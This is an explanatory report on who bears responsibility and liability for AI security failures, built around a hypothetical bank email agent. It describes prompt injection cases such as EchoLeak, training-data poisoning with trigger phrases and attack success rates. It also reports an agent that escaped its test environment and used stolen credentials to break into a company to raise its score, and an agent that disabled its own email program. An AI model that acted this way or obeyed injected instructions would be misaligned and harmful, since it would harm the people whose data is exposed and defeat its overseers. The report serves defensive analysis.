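# Who is responsible for the security of AI systems when regulators lack technical expertise

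## What is a security failure of an AI system, and who is involved in one?

An AI system is software built around a model, a program that has learned from a very large number of examples to produce text, pictures or computer actions. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines a model, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other components. Many newer systems are agents, which use software tools to do things such as read a mailbox or run code, with little step-by-step direction from a person.

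When an attacker breaks into an AI system, or the system causes damage by itself, several organisations are usually involved. One company trained the model, another built a product on it, a third deployed the product, and a public body may have been responsible for supervising them. Law and policy have not settled how to divide the duties and the cost of the damage among these parties, and the question is harder when the public body cannot check what the companies tell it.

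### Attack, misuse, and damage without an attacker

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, defines the security of an AI system as resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of the model's source code. It uses "safety" for the wider property of being unlikely to cause harm. This narrow definition of security works for engineers, but it leaves out events that look exactly like a security breach to the people affected. In a broader sense, a security failure is an event in which someone or something gains access to data, money or machines without the owner's permission, and an AI system is the target, the tool or the cause.

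An AI system is the target when an attacker steals it, corrupts it, or tricks it into working against the organisation that runs it. It is the tool when someone uses it to attack somebody else, for instance by having it write the code for a break-in. In that case, the system may be working just as its user wants. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own analyses, malicious actors and groups associated with states already use AI tools this way.

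Damage without an attacker is the least familiar of these failures. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes a cybersecurity agent whose operator had switched off its safety classifiers to measure its raw capability. Although nobody had told it to break in anywhere, the agent got out of its test environment and used stolen credentials to enter an unaffiliated company's systems. Over four and a half days, it took about 17,600 actions that investigators could later recover, all in an attempt to score higher on the test.

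These cases differ in whether anyone besides the companies can be blamed. An attack or a misuse involves a human wrongdoer, who ought to pay for everything but in practice may be anonymous, abroad or broke. There is no such person when a test goes wrong, so the question of blame concerns only the companies.

### How attackers get in

Three methods often come up in arguments about responsibility, partly because each applies to a different stage of a system's development.

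Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. This works because a language model takes in the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's text as one stream, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next.

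Poisoned training data is text that an attacker plants among the documents a model learns from so that the finished model misbehaves, often only when a particular trigger phrase appears. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of four sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with today's leading systems, and the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. Gibberish is mild damage, but in a separate experiment a planted trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused.

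A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A large model has billions of them. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and usage limits. Some developers publish their weights, so theft is a concern only for models whose weights are kept private.

### A bank, an email and the companies behind the agent

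Suppose a bank buys an agent to handle its customers' emails. The agent can read the inbox, look up customer records and send replies without an employee approving each one. A software company built the agent using another company's language model, which it pays to access. An email arrives that looks like a routine query but contains hidden text instructing the agent to collect other customers' records and send them to an outside address. The agent does so without anyone at the bank clicking on anything.

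The hypothetical attack on the bank relies on a kind of flaw that has been found in a real product. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, examines a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, that allowed a single crafted email to extract internal data without any action by the recipient. The attack combined several tricks to get past a classifier Microsoft had installed to catch injected prompts and a mechanism for removing links. *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, June 2025) reported that Microsoft had fixed the flaw and that there was no evidence anyone had exploited it maliciously. EchoLeak therefore shows that the attack on the bank is technically possible, but not how often such losses happen.

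The company that trained the model is the *developer*. It chooses the training data, shapes how the model reacts to instructions, and guards the weights. It knows the model's measured weaknesses better than any outsider can, but it probably doesn't know that this bank exists or which records the agent can open.

The *integrator* is the company that built the agent. It writes the model's standing instructions, picks the tools the agent can call and adds its own filters. It learns about the model from the developer's documents and any tests it runs itself. Integrators have few developers to choose from. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents in use, found that almost all of them run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Evaluations of the finished agent, as opposed to the model, are seldom published, and integrators often leave some of the safety work to their users.

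The bank is the user here, or *deployer*. It decides which mailbox and records to connect, whether an employee has to approve outgoing messages, and what to log. It knows what the data are worth and who would be harmed by a leak. It probably knows the least of the three companies about how the model behaves under attack.

The customers have no control over the system and may not know that an agent reads their mail. A *regulator*, meaning a public body with legal power to supervise any of these companies, is outside the chain. It knows only what the companies report and the often limited amount it has the staff and access to test for itself.

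Because knowledge and control are held by different organisations, someone has to pass the knowledge on. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out how. Developers are to document where their training data came from, the model's limits and its likely ways of failing. If they find a threat that they can't resolve, they are to tell the organisations that run the system, which are to tell its users. They should also share their test results. In the bank's case, the developer would warn the integrator about prompt injection, and the integrator would warn the bank in terms that somebody there could act on.

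The labels describe activities, and one company can do several of them. The British code uses "Developer" for anyone who creates or adapts a model or a system, which covers both the developer and the integrator of the bank's agent. It calls the bank a "System Operator". A firm that makes a model and uses it in its own organisation is both a Developer and a System Operator. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard that builds on the code, also lets one entity hold several roles. OpenAI is both developer and integrator because it trains models and builds ChatGPT on them. If the bank's own engineers had written the email agent, the bank would be integrator as well as deployer, and could not blame a supplier for that part of the work.

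### Four meanings of "responsible"

Who was responsible for the leak depends on what "responsible" means, and four senses of the word matter here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness and the duties that come with a role. People arguing about AI switch between these senses without noticing.

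A party may have had a duty before the failure, as the bank had a duty to look after its customers' data whatever software it used. A party may also be at fault, which is a judgement on what it did. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining blame as causing a harm and doing so through faulty action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the party must have had control, since it makes no sense to blame someone who could not have avoided the accident by acting differently.

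Having to pay is separate from being at fault, because the law can require payment from a party that did nothing wrong. A party may also have to explain its conduct. This sense of responsibility comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens. As Cooper and colleagues describe his view, accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a regulator, a parliamentary committee or sometimes a journalist. The actor has an enforceable obligation to justify its conduct to the forum and answer its questions, and may face sanctions.

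The bank could bear some of these kinds of responsibility without the others. If it followed every instruction its supplier gave it, it had a duty and was arguably not at fault, yet it may still have to compensate its customers. It also can't explain very much, because the facts about how the model learned to treat instructions are with the developer, which never dealt with the customers. Cooper and colleagues point out that a society may choose to hold accountable the party with the most money, or the one best able to explain what happened, even if that party did not directly cause the harm. But an explanation is of little use to a forum that can't tell whether it is true.

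### The rules on who pays

Under *negligence*, a party pays damages only if it took less care than the law required and harm resulted. The claimant has to show what the defendant should have done differently. A customer suing the integrator might argue that a competent builder would never have let an agent that reads emails from strangers send records to any address. The argument is plausible, but to win, the customer needs evidence about how the agent worked, which the integrator holds.

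Under *strict liability*, a party is liable for harm even if it took reasonable care. The classic example is keeping wild animals. If a tiger escapes and injures someone, its keeper must pay damages, however good the fence was.

Liability for a *product defect* is close to strict liability. A court focuses more on the product than on the maker's diligence, and may consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, or whether the maker should have given a warning. This approach is hard to apply to a model because nobody chose its exact output. Hilbert compares the developer to the maker of a die, who chooses the number of faces and their balance but not the result of any particular throw. On this view, the developer is responsible for the odds it built in, and for failing to disclose bad outcomes it knew about or should have known about. It is also unclear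 whether a model counts as a product. An old scheme in Queensborough Community College's textbook *Computers, Information Technology, the Internet, Ethics, Society and Human Values* applies strict liability to a software product and negligence to a professional's modifications of it for a client. This would divide the bank's case between developer and integrator. Courts have not drawn the line so clearly, though Hilbert reports that at least one has treated an entire AI chatbot as a product.

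*Joint and several liability* lets victims collect their full compensation from any one of the liable parties. Suppose a court finds the integrator 50% to blame, the bank 30% and the developer 20%. If each owed only its own share, the customers would have to collect from all three, and they would lose half their compensation if the integrator had gone bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the whole sum from the bank, which then has to recover what it can from the other two and bears whatever the integrator cannot pay. According to Hilbert, courts use this rule when several actors' choices jointly produced a harm and nobody can cleanly separate their contributions.

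### The problem of many hands

Writing about ordinary software in 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum observed that when many people contribute to a mishap, "it may not be obvious who is to blame", because the most visible cause of the harm is often far from the decision that mattered. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, describe the levels at which this happens. No one person makes all the decisions in a company. Different groups of engineers write different parts of a system, and some parts are borrowed from outsiders. Programs depend on other programs, and sometimes on hardware that may itself be faulty.

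Machine learning makes responsibility harder to assign. Many people have already contributed to a third-party model before an integrator starts work on it, and its developer designed it for general use, not for this bank's inbox. After the leak, the developer can say that it warned of prompt injection, the integrator can say that the bank chose which records to connect, and the bank can say that it bought a finished product from specialists. These statements may all be true. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* describes agents built in layers as a case where "no single entity bears clear responsibility".

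*Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists the agent itself among the candidates for blame, along with the framework developers who gave it unrestricted command-line access and the model provider whose training left it open to manipulation. Blaming the agent is no use, because it has no money and can't be at fault in the sense that matters. Nissenbaum compared such blame to blaming the bullet for a shooting. When several agents trigger one another's actions, the chain of responsibility is longer and includes more owners, users and designers.

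People can still be answerable for such harms. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing them as a technical challenge that people can address. Hilbert goes further and argues that a human decision lies behind every layer of a machine-learning system, from the goal set in training to the permissions granted in use, so responsibility can be spread thinly along the chain but never disappears. This seems right, but it leaves open how much responsibility each party bears. Hilbert acknowledges this with a case in which one company supplies the training data, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it. Proving each company's share of the harm is difficult under existing law, and the bank's customers would have to attempt it as outsiders to all four.

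## Which party can actually prevent the failure?

It makes little sense to hold a company responsible for a leak it could not have prevented. Before asking who should pay for the leak from the bank's email agent, it helps to identify which party could have prevented it at each point. Only the developer controls some of these points. But the safeguard most likely to have stopped this leak was a hard limit on which records the agent could open and where it could send them, and the integrator and the bank controlled that safeguard.

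### The training data

Only the developer can keep planted documents out of a model's training text, but doing so is hard. As few as 250 documents can be enough to plant a trigger, and the developer would have to spot them in a collection too large for any staff to read. ETSI accepts in its standard that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". It asks them instead to record where each piece of public data came from, such as the address of the web page, and when they collected it. These records can't prevent the first attack, but if somebody later reports a poisoned page, the developer can check whether that page went into its model.

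The integrator and the bank never see the training text. ETSI requires companies to re-run evaluations on a released model they intend to use, which can reveal general weaknesses. But a planted trigger does nothing until someone enters the right phrase, and the testers don't know the phrase. If the integrator trains the model further on the bank's old correspondence, the integrator, like the developer, has to guard against planted text in the material it uses.

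### Why a model follows instructions from strangers

The developer also mostly controls how the model reacts to a command hidden in an email. David C explains the difficulty by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database carries it out. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

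Current language models don't support such a separator because they read the integrator's instructions and the stranger's email as one stream. A developer can train the model to favour the integrator's instructions, and an integrator can put markers around the email to label it as data. Both measures make the model less likely to follow the attacker's instructions, but neither rules it out, and David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

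OpenAI attacks its own browser agent with an automated system so that it can patch weaknesses before criminals use them, according to its post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). In the same post, as Fortune (2025) reported, the company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### How well the defences hold

How much a developer has reduced the risk of prompt injection depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, contestants had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final reply to its user. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5%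 against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues regard these figures as an upper bound for attacks of this type, because contestants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for. But an email costs almost nothing to send. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 emails would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but successes in the contest kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate.

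The contest used models from 2025, and some newer ones fall for fewer than 1% of the attacks it produced, but that rate doesn't show how they would handle attacks revised to beat them. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used AI agents to revise each attack after it failed, with up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model they tested, resisted every attack in 66 scenarios, while the other six models each did so in between one and ten. The researchers had switched off Google's protections outside the model, and the attacks aimed to trigger irrelevant actions that were not necessarily harmful, so the result measures whether a model sticks to its instructions, not how often a finished product would leak data. In a smaller trial with the outer protections on, their attacks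 still succeeded against an older Gemini model in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries.

One of their comparisons matters a great deal for assigning blame. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario for 150 tries. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack, it resisted in 87% of them. A developer could therefore test a model honestly, release it unchanged, and find it vulnerable months later because attackers have gained access to better models.

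Attacks from real websites show the same gap in success between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections that a working browser agent had encountered and tested them on seven models across 1,024 tasks. The unchanged injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. After up to 64 tries with revisions, they succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five. Attacks that required the agent to change something, rather than just give a distorted answer, succeeded less often, at 8% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5. Sending customer records to an outsider probably belongs in this harder category.

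The integrator can add a separate detector that screens emails before the agent reads them, but it will raise some false alarms. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general model they used as a detector, flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. If it did the same with email, a bank that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day would have to check about 1,400 of them by hand. A small detector they trained for the purpose flagged 1% to 7% of harmless pages. Asking the agent's own model to watch for attacks is not enough either, because in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had correctly flagged the page as an attack in a separate test.

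### What the agent is allowed to do

The integrator and the bank can limit an agent's permissions without having to guess how an attacker will phrase anything. David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", meaning a privileged program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. He passes on the design rule that while an agent is processing material from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person.

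Under this rule, when the bank's agent handles a customer's email, ordinary program code outside the model would let it open only that customer's record and reply only to the address the bank has on file. A hidden instruction to collect other customers' records would then fail, however persuasive it was. The integrator has to build this control, so it needs to know which of the agent's tools are dangerous in combination. The bank has to switch it on, and needs to know which records are sensitive and who may see them. Neither needs to know much about how the model works.

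Experiments support this approach, though the evidence is thinner than for the failure of defences inside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) covers Progent, a system that applies permission rules outside the model. Across three applications, Progent cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to get around it did no better. But the adapted attack was a single handwritten one, tested on a relatively weak model, and the paper calls the contrast with defences inside the model "suggestive, not conclusive". *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups against more than 20,000 attacks. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary code to check each response before delivery,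 and it had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The bank would find such a check harder to build, because the experiment had only a few known secrets to protect, whereas customer details also appear in legitimate replies.

Narrow permissions can't stop the agent from giving a customer a wrong answer, and they don't help if the attacker has taken over the customer's real mailbox. They also make the agent less useful, because some tasks, such as tracing a payment between two customers, require opening both customers' records. Each exception made for such a task gives an attacker another target. If the remaining risk is too high, David C advises that the task may not suit a language model. The bank, as the deployer, can always choose not to connect the agent to its records, which is the only complete protection any of the three companies has against this leak.

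### Monitoring and updates

The bank, or whoever runs the agent for it, is in the best position to notice an attack in progress. Attackers usually need several attempts to get the wording right, so a run of failed requests to the agent's tools can be an early warning. A successful injection can leave the agent's replies looking normal, so somebody also has to examine the log of what the agent did. Dziemian and colleagues, however, consider these logs too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. Examining the log also can't undo an email that has already been sent, so it limits the damage from a second leak more than from the first.

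Only the developer can update a model whose weights it keeps private. ETSI requires security updates "where possible" and contingency plans for when no update is available. That qualification fits prompt injection well. An update can also break safeguards that the integrator tested on the old model. ETSI therefore recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model, test its security again, and let the companies that depend on it try it first. If a developer changes the model without warning, the integrator can't catch broken safeguards before the update takes effect.

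### The model borrowed from cloud computing

Cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, have faced a similar question for years and answered it with the shared responsibility model. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) summarizes the model as security "of" the cloud for the provider and security "in" the cloud for the customer. The provider protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart, while the customer protects its own data, accounts and settings. The provider's share grows with how much it supplies. A bank that rents bare servers has to secure nearly everything it runs on them, while a bank that rents a finished email service mainly has to protect its settings and its users.

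This works because the two halves are separate. A provider's systems can be sound while a customer leaves a folder open to the public, and an investigator can usually tell which of them was at fault. The bank's agent has no such separation, because the developer's model processes the stranger's email directly. The attack arrived through the customer's data and succeeded because of a property of the provider's product, so it belongs to both halves. The cloud provider can also promise that one customer will not see another's files, whereas a model developer can only give a probability that the model will resist an attack, and that probability falls as attackers improve.

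### Two ways to divide the work

Two published schemes try to adapt this kind of division to AI. ETSI's standard grew out of the British code of practice and, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, guidelines by the British and American cybersecurity agencies. It assigns duties by role. Besides Developers and System Operators, it includes Data Custodians, who control permissions for the data a system uses. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, divides a system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. Its guiding principle is that each component should have "exactly one accountable party". CoSAI considers older three-layer cloud schemes inadequate partly because they don't cover training data or the limits of what an agent may do.

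CoSAI's worked example is a chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection, so the two schemes are easy to compare using the bank's case.

| What went wrong at the bank | Who answers for it under ETSI | Who answers for it under CoSAI |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeyed hidden text | Developers and System Operators | Model provider |
| The agent could send records to any address | Developers and System Operators | Application developer |
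| The agent could open every customer's record | Data Custodians, Developers and System Operators | Deploying organisation for the choice of data, application developer for the access controls |
| The email reached the model unchecked | Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians | Application developer or customer, depending on how one classes the email |
| Nobody noticed in time | System Operators, who must keep logs | Deploying organisation, which must have an incident response plan |

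The duties in ETSI's standard overlap heavily. Of its 13 principles, only the one on documentation names a single role as primarily responsible. The bank's integrator and the company that trained the model both count as Developers, so the standard does little to settle a dispute between them. But the overlap also helps the bank, because when both companies have to limit the agent's permissions, one may do it even if the other doesn't.

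CoSAI is more definite, and probably more useful to a company drawing up a contract or an incident plan, but it doesn't apply its own principle consistently. In a finished product, it makes the customer accountable for what users type in and the application developer accountable for documents the system retrieves, though an email from a stranger could count as either. For applications built on a rented platform, it marks retrieved documents as "Shared". It also shifts accountability from the user towards the suppliers as an agent becomes more independent. For the most independent agents, the agent platform's provider and the application developer share accountability.

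CoSAI also does not say how much each failure contributed. It wants companies to ask which layer's controls failed in an incident, rather than whose fault it was. At the bank, controls failed in several layers at once. CoSAI leaves the consequences to regulation and contracts.

### When one failure runs through every layer

*Agents of Chaos* describes a case where responsibility is hard to divide under either scheme. Over two weeks, 20 researchers tried to break agents that had their own email accounts and unrestricted command-line access to their virtual machines. One agent faced a conflict over keeping some information confidential. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone.

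The people who set up the agent could have prevented the failure by adding a delete function. The owner could have prevented it by not giving the agent the power to disable the program. The model's developer might have prevented it by training the model to stop and ask, since the agents in the study could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. Any one of these steps would probably have been enough, so it is hard to single out one party as accountable.

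These agents could also rewrite their own operating instructions, so the configuration an owner approved might not be the one now running. Without a record of the changes, it may be impossible to tell whether the owner or the agent introduced the fault. ETSI recommends recording changes to a system's instructions, but addresses this recommendation to Developers, not to the System Operators whose agents may be making the changes.

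The study can't show how often any of this happens, because the researchers gave the agents very loose permissions and were looking for failures. Some of their attacks also didn't work, such as when one agent refused to help forge an email.

### Disputes over who must fix a flaw

Vendors and security researchers have already argued about these boundaries over real products. The security company Mindgard reported a vulnerability to the maker of Cursor, an AI programming tool, and published it after more than six months without a patch. According to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, Cursor then told the press that the report fell outside its bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting flaws. Cursor conceded that it should have told Mindgard so directly. Mindgard replied that responsibility can be shared only if users can see the "trust boundary",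 the point where the product's protection ends and their own job begins.

A larger dispute concerns the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created in 2024 for connecting models to outside tools and databases. OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have adopted it. Researchers at OX Security found that software built on the protocol could run a user's input as commands on the computer. Tom's Hardware reported that the cause is a design choice in the official development kits, so every developer who uses them builds software that is vulnerable by default. Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected".

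That one word is all Anthropic has explicitly said on the record, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. The fuller argument, that whoever builds on the protocol should check the input, comes from OX's account of Anthropic's position. It has some merit, because the company building the product can know which programs its users want to start, and that information isn't available to a component whose purpose is to start programs.

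OX objected to a solution that depends on 200,000 developers each checking their inputs correctly. It had evidence that many don't, because its research had led to more than ten entries in the public register of software flaws, all rated high or critical, for products built on the protocol. Both sides may be right about what is technically possible. Each developer could have fixed the flaw in its own product, and Anthropic could have made the default safer for all of them, though that might have broken some products that rely on the present design.

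## How should liability be divided between developer and deployer?

When a developer and a deployer could each have prevented a failure, liability rules determine which of them pays for it. Economists judge these rules mainly by how they affect behaviour before a failure happens. A good rule leads each company to take every precaution that is worth its cost and no others, so that the total cost to society of accidents and precautions is as low as possible.

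For the leak from the bank's email agent, the best rule by this measure makes the bank pay unless the developer was careless. A court must be able to tell whether the developer was careless, and a wrong judgment can undo the rule's benefit.

### The Hand formula and the least-cost avoider

The usual economic test of carelessness comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on a barge that sank in New York Harbor. A tug's deckhand and another company's harbourmaster had secured the barge's mooring lines badly. The barge broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours without a good excuse, so nobody called for help, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour.

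Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless too. He based the answer on three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). An owner who skips the precaution is liable if B is less than P times L. Since few precautions remove a risk entirely, economists usually compare a precaution's cost with how much it *reduces* the expected loss.

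The Hand formula shows who was careless, but not how to divide a loss among several careless parties. The court divided the losses without a formula, charging each of the three companies a third of the damage from the sinking. The barge owner paid nothing for the damage from the collision, because its attendant could not have prevented it, and the other two companies split that damage equally.

A different approach puts the whole loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, instead of dividing it. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, built a test for strict liability on this idea and argued that it was better than Hand's. Their test is easier for a court to apply because the court only has to identify the right party, which can then decide which precautions are worth taking.

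### The bank's leak in numbers

An example with invented figures shows the limits of both ideas. Suppose the bank's own engineers built the email agent, so the bank is both integrator and deployer and only two parties are involved. Without precautions, there is a 5% chance each year of a leak that costs €2 million. The developer can spend €8,000 a year training the model to resist hidden instructions better, and the bank can spend €15,000 a year limiting which records the agent opens and where it sends them.

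| Who takes precautions | Yearly chance of a leak | Expected loss | Cost of precautions | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | €100,000 | €0 | €100,000 |
| Developer only | 3% | €60,000 | €8,000 | €68,000 |
| Bank only | 2% | €40,000 | €15,000 | €55,000 |
| Both | 1% | €20,000 | €23,000 | €43,000 |

The total cost is lowest when both act. The Hand formula gives the same result, since the developer's €8,000 precaution still saves €20,000 after the bank has acted, and the bank's €15,000 precaution still saves €40,000 after the developer has acted. If neither acts, both are careless under the formula, but it doesn't determine how to divide liability between them. Whether a party is careless can also depend on what the other party did. If the developer's precaution cost €30,000, it would be worth buying while the bank did nothing, when it would save €40,000, but not once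 the bank had acted, when it would save only €20,000.

The least-cost avoider is hard to identify here. The developer's precaution is cheaper, but the bank's saves more after subtracting its cost, €45,000 compared with €32,000 for the developer's. Whichever company the court picks, the other has no reason to spend anything on precautions. The yearly cost is €55,000 if only the bank is liable and €68,000 if only the developer is.

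### Why a fixed split is fragile

Suppose instead that a law or contract fixes the shares in advance. The developer pays a share *s* of every loss, the bank pays the rest, and each company pays for its own precautions.

If the bank has acted, the developer's precaution reduces the expected loss by €20,000, but the developer keeps only its share, *s*, of that saving. It will spend the €8,000 only if *s* × €20,000 is at least €8,000, so *s* must be at least 40%. If the developer has acted, the bank's precaution reduces the expected loss by €40,000. The bank will spend €15,000 only if (1 − *s*) × €40,000 is at least €15,000, so it must bear at least 37.5% of the loss and the developer at most 62.5%.

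Both companies therefore take precautions only if the developer bears between 40% and 62.5% of the loss, so an even split works. If the developer's share were 20%, it would expect to pay €8,000 a year in losses without the precaution and €12,000 with it (€4,000 in losses plus €8,000 for the precaution), so it would not take the precaution.

Sometimes no split of liability will get both parties to take precautions. Suppose attackers get better models, as in the Google DeepMind experiments described earlier, and the developer's training becomes less effective, cutting the chance of a leak only from 5% to 4% if the bank does nothing and from 2% to 1.5% if the bank has acted. Taking both precautions is still the cheapest option, at €53,000 against €55,000 for the bank's alone. But the developer needs at least an 80% share to act and the bank needs at least 30%, and those shares add up to 110%.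 A separate integrator would need a minimum share of its own, making a workable split even less likely.

The figures also include the developer's cost as if only this bank benefited, but training a model once protects everyone who uses it. If 100 similar banks use the model, a precaution that costs €800,000 a year is as good value as the one in the table, and it is better value if more banks use it.

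### What a negligence rule achieves

A negligence rule avoids the problem because a careless company can face the whole loss rather than a fraction. Suppose a company that skipped its precaution pays for the entire leak, two careless companies share the bill, and a careful company pays nothing. If the bank has taken its precaution, the developer can spend €8,000 on its own or expect to pay €40,000 in damages. If the developer has taken its precaution, the bank can spend €15,000 or expect to pay €60,000. Both therefore take care, and the yearly cost is €43,000. How two careless companies would split the bill hardly matters, because each company does better by taking care whatever the split.

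The weakness is that the court has to know what each company could have done. Suppose it wrongly believes that developers can do nothing about prompt injection. A court could easily make this mistake, because experts do say that the problem may never be fully solved, though that doesn't mean developers can't reduce it. The developer then saves its €8,000 without being found careless, and the chance of a leak doubles from 1% to 2%. At this one bank, the total cost rises by €12,000 a year to €55,000. The bank took care, so it isn't liable either, and its customers bear the extra losses.

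A court can also demand too much. If it required a useless filter, the developer would be willing to pay up to €20,000 a year for it, because leaving it out would make the developer liable for the remaining 1% risk.

Even if courts make no mistakes, a careful company doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it engages in too much of the risky activity, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analyses in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Suppose the agent is worth €30,000 a year to the bank. The bank pays €15,000 for its own precaution and perhaps €8,000 for the developer's through the price of the model, so it gains about €7,000. But the agent's full cost, including the customers' expected losses, is €43,000, so society would be better off without it.

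Making the bank pay unless the developer was careless fixes this. The developer still has to either spend €8,000 on precautions or expect to pay €40,000. The bank expects to pay €35,000 for its own precaution and the remaining losses, or €60,000 if it does nothing. Both therefore take care, the customers get compensation, and the bank uses the agent only if it is worth more than €43,000. But if the court wrongly thinks the developer could have done nothing to prevent the losses, the bank always pays and the developer again has no reason to take precautions.

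### Walls, weak points and free riders

The bank's two precautions partly substitute for each other. One removes two percentage points of risk on its own and the other removes three, but together they remove only four. Which liability rule works depends heavily on how such efforts combine, as *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) shows with three simple cases.

In the *total effort* case, a system's reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, like the strength of a city wall that many people build. In the *weakest link* case, it depends on whoever makes the least effort, because the enemy will attack the wall at its lowest point. In the *best shot* case, it depends on whoever makes the most effort, as if there were several walls and only the highest mattered.

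AI systems can resemble any of these. If the bank and the developer both store copies of customers' emails, a thief will target whichever has worse security, so that one determines the risk. A hard limit on where the agent can send records is closer to the best-shot case, because it can stop a leak however badly the model behaves.

Varian's model starts without liability. Each party benefits if the system works and bears the cost of its own effort. When security depends on the parties' total effort or on the single best effort, only the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does anything, and the others free ride. That party does less than would be best for everyone, and it may be the wrong one for the job. For example, a bank deploying the system could end up doing all the work because it has the most to lose, even if the developer could do it more cheaply. When security depends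 on the weakest effort, nobody gains by doing more than the least motivated party, so that party sets the level for all.

When the parties in a supply chain differ in their costs, adding more of them makes a system more reliable if its security depends on their total effort, since one of them is likely to have low costs. It makes the system less reliable if security depends on the weakest link, since one of them is likely to have high costs.

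When security depends on the parties' total effort, liability can correct their incentives if the party with the lowest costs, the least-cost avoider, has to pay for everyone else's losses. Varian notes, citing Shavell, that this rule is right only in rather special circumstances. One reason is that a party guaranteed full compensation has no reason to be careful. This does no harm if another party can do all the work, but it ruins a system that is only as secure as its weakest link. Such a system needs a negligence rule, with a standard of care for each party. Each party also knows from the standard what to expect from the other, which helps because neither wants to be the only one making an effort.

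A developer usually finishes its model before the bank decides how to protect the agent. In the total effort case, acting in turn never makes the system more reliable than acting at the same time, and can make the system less reliable. A developer with a strong interest in security may do less because it knows that a less motivated bank will then have to make some effort.

The model assumes that the parties know each other's costs and that the court knows the ideal level of effort, and it mostly leaves out attackers. When Varian adds one, the result depends on which side has lower costs relative to what it stands to gain. The attacker gives up if that side is the defender, but if it is the attacker, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can and the attacks continue anyway. Prompt injection is probably often the second case, because attempts take so little effort.

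### Can the bank simply buy a safer model?

If the bank has to pay for every leak, the developer's precaution is worth €20,000 a year to the bank. The bank should be willing to pay the developer €8,000 for it, and no court would need to examine the developer's conduct.

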